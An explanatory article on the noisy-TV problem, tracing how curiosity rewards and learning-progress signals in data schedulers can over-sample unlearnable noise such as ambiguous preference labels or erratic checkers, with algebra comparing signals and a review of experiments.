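# Noisy-TV failures in training curricula that follow learning progress

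## Learning progress, curricula and the noisy television

Curriculum learning means training a machine-learning model on its data in a chosen order instead of a random one. In an automated curriculum, a program called a scheduler tracks the model's performance during training and decides which tasks or examples come next. Many schedulers base this decision on learning progress, the change in a model's performance on some data or task over a stretch of training. The reasoning is that a model benefits most from practicing tasks on which it is currently improving, since it has little left to learn from tasks it has mastered and can't yet learn from tasks far beyond its ability.

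Learning progress is hard to measure, and some proxies that are easier to compute are high on data that cannot be learned. Researchers who built curious agents ran into this first and called it the noisy-TV problem. An agent keeps returning to unpredictable data because its proxy scores randomness as learnable. Schedulers that pick training data for today's models, especially language models, may have the same fault, which could lead them to select human preference data that is ambiguous, mislabeled or planted by an attacker.

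### A television in a maze

In reinforcement learning, an agent (a program that acts in an environment) learns from numerical rewards. If rewards are rare, such as a single one at the end of a maze, an agent that moves at random may never find one and so never learn. One fix is for the agent to generate its own reward. A second model predicts what the agent will see after each action, and the agent receives a reward proportional to the prediction error. New rooms are hard to predict, so the agent goes to them. As the model learns a room, its errors there shrink and the agent moves on.

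If a television in the maze shows static, no model can predict the next frame, so the error and the reward stay high and the agent has no reason to leave. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) describe this thought experiment in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* and add that a coin flip would work as well as a screen. OpenAI's blog post on the same work, *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards*, compares the trapped agent to a gambler at a slot machine.

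More training doesn't solve the problem, because even a perfect model can't predict random events. Suppose the reward for each step is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. A perfect model of a fair coin gives each side a probability of one half, so every flip gives a reward of log 2, about 0.69, no matter how many flips came before. A television that jumps at random among 100 channels gives log 100, about 4.6, per jump. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) point out in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* that a perfect model's average reward equals the entropy of the transition, a standard measure of how random it is. A corridor that always looks the same gives such a model no reward. As the model improves, a larger share of the remaining reward therefore comes from noise.

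Burda and colleagues also tested the thought experiment directly. They built a maze of nine rooms with the goal in the room furthest from the start, put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel. The television slowed learning drastically, though some agents eventually reached the goal consistently.

Prediction error combines two kinds of uncertainty. Reducible (epistemic) uncertainty comes from the learner's ignorance and shrinks with learning, while irreducible (aleatoric) uncertainty is noise that no further data or training removes. Oudeyer, Gottlieb and Lopes (2016), in *Intrinsic motivation, curiosity, and learning*, give the example of an infant who cannot at first predict where her hand will appear when she moves her arm, but learns to with practice. She cannot learn to predict the colour of the next car to pass the window, however long she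 watches. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, write the agent's next observation as a predictable part plus a noise term. As the noise term grows, a reward for prediction error comes to measure mostly noise.

Whether something is learnable or just noise depends partly on the learner. Burda and colleagues note that a weak learning algorithm, a model too small for the job or missing information can cause the same failure in a world with no randomness. For example, the colour of the next car to come round a corner is unpredictable only to someone who can't see round it. Similarly, a training question that is noise to a small model may be useful for training a larger one.

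### Rewarding the fall in error

The first remedy predates the noisy-television example. In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, Schmidhuber (1991) described a flaw in his earlier proposal to reward prediction error. In a partly random environment, the controller settles on whatever is "inherently unpredictable" and collects reward there, although the predictor can't be expected to improve. He proposed rewarding improvement instead. In his design, an extra module estimates the predictor's likely error in each situation, and the reward is the change in that estimate after a learning step.

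A good model's average loss on the coin is 0.69 both before and after a round of practice, so the round earns no reward. A half-learned room earns reward while the model's error there is falling, and stops once the error can fall no further. Schmidhuber made the point again in *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007) with two agents, one that always sits in the dark and one in front of a screen of white noise. Neither is learning, because the first can already predict everything it sees and the second can predict nothing.

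His 1991 test used a small world of 100 states, whose reactions were partly random and partly fixed. With his new reward, the predictor's error on the fixed reactions fell up to ten times faster than under random exploration. The test did not compare the new reward with the error reward he wanted to replace. That comparison came only with a much later paper, *Curiosity-Critic* (2026), which ran both rewards in a grid world with a built-in noisy screen and found that the error reward did far worse.

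Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan brought the idea into robotics and developmental psychology in the 2000s, and the name "learning progress" comes from that work. Oudeyer and colleagues explain it with four imaginary activities. The learner's errors stay low in the first and high in the second. They fall quickly in the third and later in the fourth. A learner that goes where its errors are falling fastest mostly ignores the two flat activities, practises the quick one until it levels off, and then moves to the slower one, so it follows a curriculum that nobody had to write.

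In his conclusion, Schmidhuber recommended using the learning-progress principle to choose training examples for any kind of learning system, which is roughly what a modern data scheduler does. Measuring progress, however, requires comparing the model with itself before and after training. Burda and colleagues judged that such methods take a lot of computation and are therefore hard to scale. Builders of large systems often use a proxy that is easier to measure, such as the current loss, but this kind of proxy can bring back the noisy-TV failure.

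### What a scheduler does

Graves, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks*, brought learning progress from curiosity research into the training of ordinary neural networks, and their loop is still a good template. The scheduler keeps a weight for each task. At every step it

- turns the weights into probabilities and draws a task;
- draws a batch of examples from that task and trains the network on it;
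- measures how much the network gained, for instance the loss on the batch before the update minus the loss after it;
- adjusts the task's weight according to the gain, and starts again.

Graves and colleagues also reserve 5 percent of the draws for uniform sampling. With twenty tasks, each task therefore gets at least one draw in 400, however little the model has learned from it so far, so the scheduler can detect when an unlearnable task becomes learnable. This means the scheduler samples some noise by design. The sign of a noisy-TV failure is over-sampling, where noise makes up a larger share of the selected data than of the pool it is selected from. Their method halved the training time in some of their experiments, although they found uniform sampling "a surprisingly strong benchmark".

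*Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, splits a curriculum into a signal, which scores the data, and a rule, which turns scores into sampling probabilities. How much damage a bad signal can do depends on the rule. Suppose 5 percent of a pool is noise and the signal scores it twice as high as everything else. A rule that samples in proportion to the score draws noise about 9.5 percent of the time, while one that takes only the top-scoring 5 percent of the pool draws noise every time.

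Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026), in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, define learning progress on a task as performance after some number of further training decisions minus current performance. Future performance is unknown, so even schedulers that aim at true learning progress have to estimate it from recent measurements. The estimate includes the random error in those measurements and describes an earlier version of the learner. It gives no guidance on tasks the learner has never succeeded at. Many schedulers use absolute learning progress, the size of the change regardless of its sign, so that the learner practises forgotten tasks again. All of these choices affect the score that pure noise receives.

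Schedulers now work at three points in model training. One is the choice of tasks in reinforcement learning. A language model makes several attempts, or rollouts, at a mathematics or programming problem, a checker marks them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The standard method, GRPO, samples problems uniformly, which *Learning at the Right Pace* (2026) treats as a weakness to fix. *Actor-Curator* (2026) also selects the model's practice problems anew at each iteration. Schedulers often use the pass rate, the fraction of rollouts marked correct, and favour problems of medium difficulty. A wrong answer key or an erratic checker is the equivalent of the television's static.

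Supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce given text or answers, is another case. According to Xu and colleagues, schedulers for pretraining mostly set the proportions of whole sources, because the corpora are too large for anything finer. In later stages the pools are smaller, so a scheduler can score single examples. A scheduler that works on whole sources cannot pick out one garbled document, but it can increase the share of an entire source in which garbled documents are common.

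### Preference pairs

The remaining place is the choice of preference pairs. A preference pair is two responses to one prompt, with a label marking the better one. Developers collect these pairs from human annotators or other models to teach a language model what people want from it.

The usual mathematics of these labels is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each response a numerical reward and makes the chance that one response beats another a logistic function of the difference:

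P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

A difference of 2 gives A an 88 percent chance of winning, and a difference of zero makes the label a coin toss.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the language model on preference pairs without fitting a separate reward model. The reward for a response is a constant times the log of the ratio between the model's probability of that response and a frozen reference copy's. The loss on a pair is the negative log of the Bradley-Terry probability that the recorded winner wins, so training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to that of the rejected one.

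A pair is ambiguous if competent annotators disagree about it, so that no single label is right. If they split evenly, the lowest average DPO loss that any model can reach over their labels is log 2, or about 0.69, the same as for the coin. This is also the loss at which DPO training begins. A mislabeled pair differs because its recorded label is consistently the reverse of what competent annotators would choose.

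Unlike television static, which changes with every frame, a noisy label in a stored data set stays the same on every pass. A large model can memorise the label, and its loss on that pair then falls. This looks like progress even though the model has learned nothing that carries over to other pairs, so the definition of "unlearnable" training data has to include such pairs.

Schedulers for preference pairs already exist. In *Adaptive Batch-Wise Sample Scheduling for Direct Preference Optimization*, Huang, Ban and colleagues (2025) train a small network to pick the pairs in each batch that are most likely to help training. Part of the network's reward is the fall in DPO loss from one batch to the next, which builds on Schmidhuber's idea.

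### Two claims to test

The worry about noisy televisions in curricula is that the scheduler over-samples unlearnable data and that this over-sampling harms the trained model. These two claims need separate evidence. Over-sampling can waste training, because batches of noise take the place of useful ones, or it can cause the model to learn something false.

Huang and colleagues corrupted 20 percent of the preference labels in a well-known data set from the AI company Anthropic and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on it with ordinary DPO. Performance dropped significantly. This is good evidence that bad labels hurt, but the test used no scheduler, so the bad labels took up only their 20 percent share of the training. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) tests whether progress signals favour noisy samples. Its controlled experiments let different signals choose among image-classification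 tasks with a known amount of noise, and record which samples each signal favours. They don't show how much a language model would suffer if its scheduler favoured noisy samples. The model might well be unharmed if random labels pull it in opposite directions and cancel out.

Testing the second claim also requires comparing results on clean and noisy pools. *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics* (2026) compared scheduling strategies on Sudoku, programming and mathematics problems, and no single strategy was best on all of them. A scheduler can therefore lose to uniform sampling for reasons unrelated to noise. To attribute the loss to over-sampling, an experimenter has to run both methods on each pool and check whether noise lowers the scheduler's performance more than that of uniform sampling.

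## What each scheduling signal scores on data that cannot be learned

A scheduler over-samples noise when its signal gives noise a high score. For the signals in common use, we can work out that score with a few lines of algebra. The test case is a fair coin, meaning a task or label with two outcomes that are equally likely whatever the model does. If the model already predicts 50 percent for each side, it has nothing left to learn, so an ideal signal would score the coin at zero.

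### Loss and gradient norm

Loss fails this test because it stays at the label's entropy, which is also why prediction error traps a curious agent. For a label that is equally likely to be any of k classes, that entropy is log k, or 0.69 for two classes, 1.10 for three and 1.39 for four. A mastered example has a loss near zero, so ranking by loss puts the most random data first.

Some samplers use the gradient instead. The gradient on an example shows how to change the model's parameters to reduce the loss on that example fastest, and its length (the gradient norm) measures how strongly the loss responds to such a change. Suppose a model predicts heads on a fair coin with probability s = 1/(1 + e^−z), where training adjusts z. The derivative of the loss with respect to z is s − 1 after heads and s after tails. At s = 0.5, these are −0.5 and +0.5, which cancel on average, so training leaves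 the model roughly where it was. But the squared gradient norm is 0.25 for every flip, no matter how many flips came before.

Because of this cancellation, one possible fix is to average gradients before measuring them. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* does something similar by multiplying each sample's gradient, parameter by parameter, by a running average of earlier gradients. Gradients that keep the same direction build up in that average, while the random gradients from coin flips mostly cancel.

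### Progress on the batch just practised

Exact learning progress, the fall in the model's expected loss on the task as a whole, is zero for the fair coin once the model has learned the odds. While it is still learning them, the model makes a small amount of progress. If a coin lands heads 70 percent of the time and the model starts by predicting 50 percent, the model's expected loss can fall from 0.69 to 0.61, after which no further progress is possible.

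Nobody can observe the expected loss, so schedulers estimate it. The cheapest estimate is the fall in loss on the practice batch itself, which Graves and colleagues call prediction gain. Their analysis shows that this estimate is biased towards noise. For a small learning rate α and plain gradient descent,

expected prediction gain ≈ α × (length of the average gradient)² + α × (variance of the gradient)

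The first term is the true progress. The second is positive whenever the gradient differs between examples, as it does between heads and tails. If two tasks have equal true progress, prediction gain is higher for the one with more gradient variance.

The coin example shows where the extra term comes from. With α = 0.1, one flip of heads moves z from 0 to 0.05, and the loss on heads drops from 0.693 to 0.668, so the scheduler records a gain of 0.025. A flip of tails moves z to −0.05 and gives the same gain. But if the scheduler checks the model on a new flip, half the time the loss has dropped by 0.025 and half the time it has risen by slightly more, so the average gain is about zero.

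This second measurement is self prediction gain, which Graves and colleagues show is an unbiased estimate of true progress under the same approximation. It varies more from one measurement to the next because it depends on two samples. Larger batches also reduce the spurious gain. Averaging the loss over 32 flips divides the gradient variance by 32 and shrinks the spurious gain from 0.025 to about 0.0008.

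### Absolute progress estimated from a few attempts

In reinforcement learning, a scheduler often has only a record of which attempts succeeded. *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning* (Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues, 2017) describes a family of schedulers for this case. They estimate the slope of the learner's score on each task and sample tasks by the slope's absolute value, so that the learner returns to tasks it has forgotten.

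The simplest estimate compares the success rate over the latest n attempts with the rate over the n attempts before. Call the difference D. If the task succeeds with the same probability p throughout, D averages zero, but any single D is almost never exactly zero. Each window's success rate has variance p(1−p)/n, so D has a standard deviation of √(2p(1−p)/n). The average absolute value of a bell-shaped variable centred on zero is about 0.80 standard deviations, which gives

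expected |D| on an unchanging task ≈ 2√(p(1−p)/(πn))

For the fair coin this is 1/√(πn). The table compares it with a task where the learner really improves, from a success rate of 0.30 in the first window to 0.40 in the second.

| Task | Expected absolute difference, n = 16 | Expected absolute difference, n = 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip, nothing learned | 0.14 | 0.035 |
| True rise from 0.30 to 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
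| Impossible task, p = 0 | 0 | 0 |

With 16 attempts per window, the two scores are nearly the same. The coin scores higher than the improving task in about 46 percent of comparisons, with ties split evenly. With 256 attempts, it still scores higher in about 10 percent.

Suppose 10 percent of the tasks in a pool are coins, the learner improves at this rate on another 10 percent, and it always fails or always passes the rest. A scheduler that samples in proportion to |D| oversamples the coins, which make up 47 percent of its draws at n = 16 and 26 percent at n = 256.

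The impossible task scores exactly zero because every attempt fails in both windows. A scheduler of this type therefore handles impossible tasks well, and random outcomes are the greater danger. But an impossible task can also have random outcomes. If an erratic checker passes half of all answers to an impossible question, the recorded results for that question will look like coin flips.

Longer windows lower the coin's score only slowly, in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of attempts per window. Pushing the score below 0.01 takes about 3,200 attempts per window, or 400 visits at eight rollouts a visit. That is feasible for a few dozen broad tasks but not for each question in a pool of many thousands. Long windows can also miss a burst of improvement that ends before the window fills.

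The score also depends on whether the scheduler averages the changes before or after taking absolute values. In the basic version of their method, Matiisen and colleagues keep a moving average of the signed changes and take the absolute value of that average, so a coin's positive and negative changes mostly cancel. A scheduler that averages the absolute changes instead gives the coin the full 0.14 however long it runs.

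Dropping the absolute value brings the coin's average score to zero, but noise can still mislead a scheduler that picks the highest scores. Among 100 coins with n = 16, the highest score will typically be a rise of about 0.44, more than four times the true improvement in the example. A safer rule uses the formula above as a noise floor. Since the scheduler already has p and n, it can subtract the score that an unchanging task would get, or ignore any change smaller than two standard deviations.

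### Pass rates near one half

For a fixed n, the noise floor is proportional to √(p(1−p)). Many schedulers for language models are designed to favor tasks where nearly the same quantity is high. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) uses √(p(1−p)) as its score, and the learnability score p(1−p) is its square. Both are largest at a pass rate of one half.

The main reason lies in how group-based methods such as GRPO turn marks into updates. For each question the model produces a group of G rollouts, and each rollout gets an advantage:

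advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / (the group's standard deviation)

Training raises the probability of rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. If all the rollouts pass or all fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the question contributes no gradient.

If each rollout succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group of G rollouts includes both successes and failures is 1 − p^G − (1−p)^G. With eight rollouts, this is 99 percent at p = 0.5 and 34 percent at p = 0.05. Groups that all succeed or all fail can waste many rollouts. In *SPEED-RL*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2025) had two models attempt each of 1,000 mathematics problems 50 times. The 1.5-billion-parameter model failed every attempt on about 34 percent of the problems, and the 7-billion-parameter model on about 26 percent.

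Zhang and colleagues also prove a theorem about the signal-to-noise ratio of the gradient, defined as the squared length of the average gradient divided by its variance. For N ≥ 3 rollouts and a pass rate below 1/4 or above 3/4,

signal-to-noise ratio < 4N p(1−p)

The proof splits the variance into a part caused by chance variation in how many rollouts pass, which it calculates exactly, and a remainder. When the pass rate p is tiny, all rollouts fail in nearly every group, which gives no gradient, while a rare success gives a large one, so the estimate is mostly noise. With 24 rollouts and a pass rate of 1 percent, the ratio is below 0.95. When the ratio is below 1, the lower bound on the improvement from one training step is negative, so it no longer guarantees improvement.

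Since September 2025 the preprint has carried a notice that it contains an issue under investigation and that its conclusions may change. The notice does not name the issue, but the variance calculation behind this theorem is short and correct when checked by hand. A larger problem is that the theorem gives only an upper limit, so it shows that extreme pass rates are bad for learning but not that intermediate ones are good. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that an optimal curriculum must prioritise questions of intermediate difficulty.

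Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, also arrive at one half, but by a different argument. They measure the distance (a KL divergence) between the starting model and the best model under a penalty of strength β for moving away from the start. They state that this distance is at least p(1−p)/(2β²), where p is the starting model's success rate, and this bound peaks at p = 0.5. The inequality is false as written, because at p = 0.5 and β = 1 their own formula gives a distance of 0.120, below the claimed minimum of 0.125. The expression is a good approximation when the penalty is strong. When the penalty is weak, the distance peaks at a lower p. At β = 0.1, for example, it is 4.3 for p = 0.5 and 6.7 for p = 0.1.

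Experiments provide better support for preferring questions of medium difficulty. In *Prompt Curriculum Learning for Efficient LLM Post-Training*, Gao, Kim and colleagues compared prompts of different difficulty across several models and data sets. They found that training was most sample-efficient on prompts the model had roughly an even chance of getting right. Recent schedulers also favor such prompts. *FADE* (2026) scores a question by the chance that a group of answers will be mixed, with some right and some wrong, and adds a bonus if the question's pass rate is still uncertain. The bonus shrinks as evidence comes in, but a question about a coin flip keeps a score close to the maximum because its groups are almost always mixed.

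### A coin flip and a half-learned skill

All of these arguments assume that a rollout passes because of what the model wrote. If the mark is a coin flip, the average gradient and the signal-to-noise ratio are both zero, but p(1−p) is at its maximum of 0.25, the same score as a skill the model has half learned.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, give a formula that separates the two cases. They describe a checker by J, the rate at which it passes correct answers minus the rate at which it passes wrong ones. Let w be the share of the model's answers that are really wrong, q the pass rate that the checker reports, and η the learning rate. In their simplified model of GRPO,

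rate of change of w = −η × J/√(q(1−q)) × w²(1−w)²

For a model that is right half the time, three very different checkers can produce the same reported pass rate, q = 0.5, and the same learnability score, 0.25. With a perfect checker (J = 1), w falls at a rate of η/8. With a checker that passes each answer with probability one half (J = 0), w does not change. With a checker that passes 20 percent of correct answers and 80 percent of wrong ones (J = −0.6), the model gets steadily worse.

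The scores diverge only as the model learns the real skill. Its pass rate on that skill climbs from 0.5 to, say, 0.95, and the score drops from 0.25 to about 0.05, while the coin's score stays at 0.25. If coins make up 5 percent of a pool and everything else follows this path, a scheduler that samples in proportion to p(1−p) gives coins 5 percent of its draws at the start and about 22 percent at the end.

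A scheduler could look for questions whose pass rate stays near one half despite practice, although this needs enough attempts to separate a slow rise from chance. Detecting an erratic checker takes less work, because marking the same answer twice and getting different marks reveals randomness in the checker. This test misses a wrong answer key, which gives the same wrong mark every time.

*Goldilocks RL* points out that a predicted pass rate near one half may come from a predictor that cannot tell very easy questions from very hard ones. If half the questions in such a mixture always pass and half always fail, a scheduler that applies p(1−p) to the predicted 0.5 gives every question the top score, even though none produces a gradient. *Goldilocks RL* avoids this by training its selector to predict how much the rewards in a group will vary. This does not help with coins, because their rewards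 do vary.

Experimenters can also mistake luck for learning on random rewards. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proves that training whose inputs are independent of the answer key provides no information about the key, but choosing among finished runs by their test scores does. Picking the best of eight runs can add up to log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Even 3 bits may correspond to a large difference in score, so a single selected run is poor evidence that a model learned from noise.

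### Labels that stay wrong

So far the coin has been flipped again on each visit, but a stored label stays fixed, so a large network can memorise it. The loss on that example then falls from 0.69 towards zero, so even an exact measurement of progress on the training loss is positive. Progress can be even larger on a mislabeled example. If the model gives the recorded label a probability of only 5 percent, the loss starts at 3.0 and falls nearly to zero as the model memorises the label.

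None of this progress appears on held-out data (examples kept out of training) if the errors are random, and performance may even get worse. If a network that has memorised coin flips becomes 95 percent confident on new ones too, its average loss on them is 1.52, compared with 0.69 for a network that predicts one half.

*Gradient-Momentum Coupling* tests both kinds of noise. It divides ten image classes into groups of one, two, three and four classes and draws each image's target at random from its group. In one condition, the target changes at every visit. In the other, each image keeps one arbitrary target for the whole run, which the network can only memorise.

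When the targets change, a scheduler that follows the change in loss stays close to uniform sampling. When the targets are fixed, both this scheduler and the momentum-based one shift towards the groups whose loss is falling fastest, even though the targets are arbitrary. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* acknowledges that its signal does not separate memorisation from useful learning. The experiment couldn't measure how much this harms performance on new images, because it evaluated the network on the same fixed assignments used for training.

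A signal based on progress does at least fall once the network has memorised the label, whereas a label that changes at every visit keeps the loss high indefinitely. If the network later forgets the label, absolute learning progress rises again and the curriculum returns to the example.

The remedy is to measure progress on examples the network has not trained on. Self prediction gain does this if its second sample is new. Graves and colleagues also consider measuring progress on the developer's target task. This would expose memorisation, but they found that the measurement tends to be very noisy, and the network may make no progress on a hard target task early in training.

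Held-out data helps only if its labels are sound. Suppose annotators consistently prefer the longer of two answers, even when it is worse. A network can learn that rule, and its loss will also fall on held-out labels from the same annotators, so progress measured on held-out loss will be high.

### Reducible loss and its reference model

Reducible loss tries to remove the noise from the loss by subtraction. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, started from the question of which training example would most improve the model's predictions on a held-out set. Training on every candidate to find out would be far too slow. Bayes' rule lets them turn the question around: an example tells the model about the held-out set exactly as much as the held-out set tells the model about the example. The second quantity is easy to compute as a difference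 between two losses:

reducible loss = loss of the current model − loss of a model that has also trained on the held-out set

In practice, the second model is replaced with a reference model trained only on the held-out set, so the reference model's losses can be computed once, before the main training starts.

For the coin, both models predict one half, so each has a loss of 0.69 and the difference between them, which is the score, is 0. A randomly mislabeled example can also score zero, for instance when both models give the recorded label a probability of 5 percent and so both have a loss of 3.0. An example that the current model gets wrong and the reference model gets right scores high, as intended.

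The subtraction is less exact when the reference model is weaker than the current model. Suppose that in a two-class problem the current model is 95 percent sure of the true class and the reference is 80 percent sure. A mislabeled example then scores 3.0 − 1.6 = 1.4, while a correctly labeled one scores slightly below zero. This could move mislabeled examples up the ranking late in training. But in tests with random label errors, Mindermann and colleagues found that even with a small, inaccurate reference, corrupted examples made up a smaller share of the selected examples than of the pool.

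Labelling errors are more serious when the held-out data shares them. If the reference has learned the annotators' mistake, it may give the wrong label a probability of 95 percent, for a loss of 0.05. A current model that still favours the right answer has a loss of 3.0 on the same example. The reducible loss is 2.95, so the scheduler prioritises the example as something useful the model has yet to learn. Random errors do not cause this, because the reference cannot learn to predict them from held-out data, but consistent errors do. The derivation assumes that the held-out set comes from the same distribution as the training set, so a developer who sets aside a tenth of the training data gets a reference with the same consistent errors.

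Continuing to train the reference model on the selected examples can also cause the scheduler to keep picking corrupted ones. Both models learn a little of a corrupted example each time it is picked, so both losses fall, and the difference between them may stay large enough for the scheduler to pick it again. With a frozen reference, only the current model's loss falls, so the example's score drops each time. Mindermann and colleagues confirmed that the scheduler selected more corrupted examples when the reference was trained along the way.

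### Expected information gain

Expected information gain measures how much the model's beliefs would change, on average, if it learned the answer. It requires a collection of hypotheses, such as several networks trained on the same data, and has the form

expected information gain = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the separate predictions

Information gain is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of each hypothesis's prediction. When a coin is known to be fair, every hypothesis gives heads a probability of one half, so both terms are 0.69 nats and the gain is zero. *JUCAL* (2026) makes the general point that a model with the exact probabilities has no reducible uncertainty left, even if those probabilities are spread over several outcomes. If half the hypotheses instead give heads a probability of 1 and the other half give tails a probability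 of 1, the average prediction is still 50 percent, but the second term is zero and the gain is 0.69 nats.

A coin of unknown bias falls in between. If every bias is equally likely at first, the expected information gain from the first flip is 0.19. After about 100 roughly even flips, the gain from the next is about 0.005, so the scheduler flips the coin for a while and then moves on. Learning progress on the coin also fades to zero, and Hou, An and Du prove a formal link between information gain and the progress-based reward in their *Beyond Noisy-TVs*.

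Large networks can only approximate the collection of hypotheses, and a poor approximation makes noise score above zero again. Suppose several networks have each memorised different coin flips, so that half give heads a probability of 0.9 and half give it 0.1. The formula then yields a gain of 0.37, even though there is nothing to learn about the coin. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) notes that splitting entropy this way does not always cleanly separate reducible from irreducible uncertainty, and that estimates based on dropout (switching off random parts of one network to imitate several) are unstable.

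Information gain can mislead a scheduler even when it is calculated exactly. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) constructs a case in which the information-gain term stays at log 2 however much ordinary data the model receives, because the answer depends on a hidden fact that this data never reveals. A single observation of another kind would be enough to determine the answer. A scheduler that ranked topics by this score and could draw only ordinary examples would keep returning to such a topic without ever learning the answer, as it would with a noisy television, even though the outcome isn't random.

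### The signals compared

The scores below are for a fair coin, reflipped at each visit, after the model has learned the odds. The last column also covers wrong labels that stay the same.

| Signal | Score on the coin | What the signal needs in order to be safe |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.69, permanently | An estimate of the irreducible part, to subtract |
| Squared gradient norm | 0.25 per flip, permanently | Averaging of gradients before taking the length |
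| Prediction gain on the same batch | About α × the gradient variance | A second, fresh batch for the measurement |
| Exact learning progress | 0 | Measurement on held-out data with sound labels |
| Absolute learning progress from two windows of n attempts | 1/√(πn), or 0.14 at n = 16 | Long windows, or subtraction of the noise floor |
| Learnability score p(1−p) | 0.25, the maximum | A reliable checker, and a check that practice moves the pass rate |
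| Reducible loss | 0 | A well-calibrated, frozen reference model that does not share the label errors |
| Expected information gain | 0 | Hypotheses that have not memorised noise, and data that can settle the question |

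## Experiments with curious agents and with people

The scores in the last section predict which signals should lead a learner into noise, and experiments can check whether the learner gets stuck there. The simplest experiments add a source of noise to a curious agent's environment, so the experimenter knows exactly which observations are unlearnable and can compare the agent's behaviour with and without them.

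### Televisions with a remote control

Ordinary video games rarely contain such a trap. Burda and colleagues trained agents on curiosity alone in 48 Atari games, among other environments, and saw no noisy-TV behaviour in the games, so they built their maze with the television. In the same maze without the television, agents rewarded only at the goal never found it, while agents with an added curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time.

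The television also slowed learning with a version of their curiosity reward in which the agent's model predicts a summary of the next image instead of the image itself. A separate network learns the summary by guessing which action the agent took between two images, so the summary should leave out anything the agent can't influence, such as traffic outside a window. But the agent in the maze had an action that changed the channel, so it could influence the television.

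Noise that appears whatever the agent does adds about the same reward to every action, so it gives the agent no reason to prefer any of them. But if the agent can switch the noise on, it has a reason to keep doing so. A data scheduler always has this kind of control, because it decides which data the model sees next.

Later in 2018, Burda and colleagues proposed random network distillation, which changes what the model has to predict. A network with fixed random weights turns each observation into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to reproduce that list. The list depends only on the observation, not on chance, and the second network is large enough to learn it. Its error should therefore stay high only on observations unlike those it has trained on. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, their best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level, while the best earlier methods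 without special help found about half.

A television can still defeat this method if every frame shows a picture the agent has never seen. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022) showed that this happens in practice in *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*. In a small grid world of four or six rooms, they changed an otherwise unused action, "done", so that it filled about half of the agent's next observation with random values. An agent rewarded for prediction error then visited far fewer states, and so did one that used random network distillation.

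The same grid world did not trap an agent rewarded by the disagreement among an ensemble of prediction networks. This agrees with the algebra, because disagreement is a practical approximation of expected information gain. The agent did worse in the games Mario and Space Invaders, where Mavor-Parker and colleagues added an action that replaced the next frame with random photographs. It did worse still in Mario when they used random pixels instead. They attribute this to the very large number of new states in such a trap, which overwhelms the approximation.

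They also found a naturally occurring trap in the Atari game Bank Heist, where the player drives a car through mazes and robs banks. The banks move to random places whenever the car leaves a maze and re-enters. An agent curious about the things it could influence explored for a while, then began repeatedly driving in and out of the maze and dropping dynamite. It could not predict the new positions of the banks or the explosions. Most of the other agents avoided this trap, but they didn't explore the maze very well either.

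### Subtracting the predicted noise

Mavor-Parker and colleagues' own method, the aleatoric mapping agent, estimates the noise and takes it out of the reward. Its network makes two predictions for each pixel, the expected value and the variance around it:

reward = squared prediction error − weight × predicted variance

To learn the variance v, the network minimises

loss = squared error / v + λ log v

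The first term penalises a variance that is too small, and the second penalises one that is too large. Setting the derivative to zero gives v = (average squared error)/λ. With λ = 1 and a weight of 1, the two parts of the reward cancel on average for pure noise. With λ = 10 and the same weight, the predicted variance is only a tenth of the average squared error, so the other nine tenths remain as reward.

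With well-chosen settings, the television hardly affected exploration in the grid world, and the method was the only one tested that did not fail badly in Mario with random pixels. But the results depended heavily on the settings. In the grid world, with λ = 0.1, the agent found 100 new states without the television and 92 with it. With λ = 1, it found 85 without the television and 5 with it, although algebraically the average reward for the noise is zero at that setting.

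Mavor-Parker and colleagues attribute this to the grid world's sparse observations, which make the network less likely to predict variance. Clipping may also have contributed, because they limited rewards in this world to between 0 and 1. If negative values become zero, a reward that averaged zero before clipping has a positive average afterwards. Taking the absolute value of learning progress has the same effect.

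In Mario the method worked with more settings, but with λ = 10 the agent got only 451 units into the level when the television was present, compared with 1,092 when it was absent. The experimenters could find good settings because they knew where the noise was and could run each game with and without it. A developer whose pool contains unlabelled noise can't do this, because they have no noise-free version to compare against.

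### Learning Progress Monitoring

The most direct test of learning progress as a remedy is Learning Progress Monitoring, which Hou and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. It uses two networks. The dynamics model predicts the next observation from the current observation and the agent's action. The error model predicts how wrong the previous version of the dynamics model would have been in the same situation. The agent then

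- takes an action and records the logarithm of the dynamics model's mean squared error on what it sees;
- stores that error, with the observation and action, in a short queue of about 100 entries;
- retrains both networks at regular intervals, the dynamics model on past transitions and the error model on the queue, which holds errors made before the update.

The reward at each step is the difference between the two:

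reward = predicted log error of the previous model − log error of the current model

Because the reward uses logarithms, halving the error gives a reward of log 2, or about 0.69, whether the error was large or small. On static, the average reward is zero, as in Schmidhuber's 1991 design, which also used a separate module to estimate the predictor's error.

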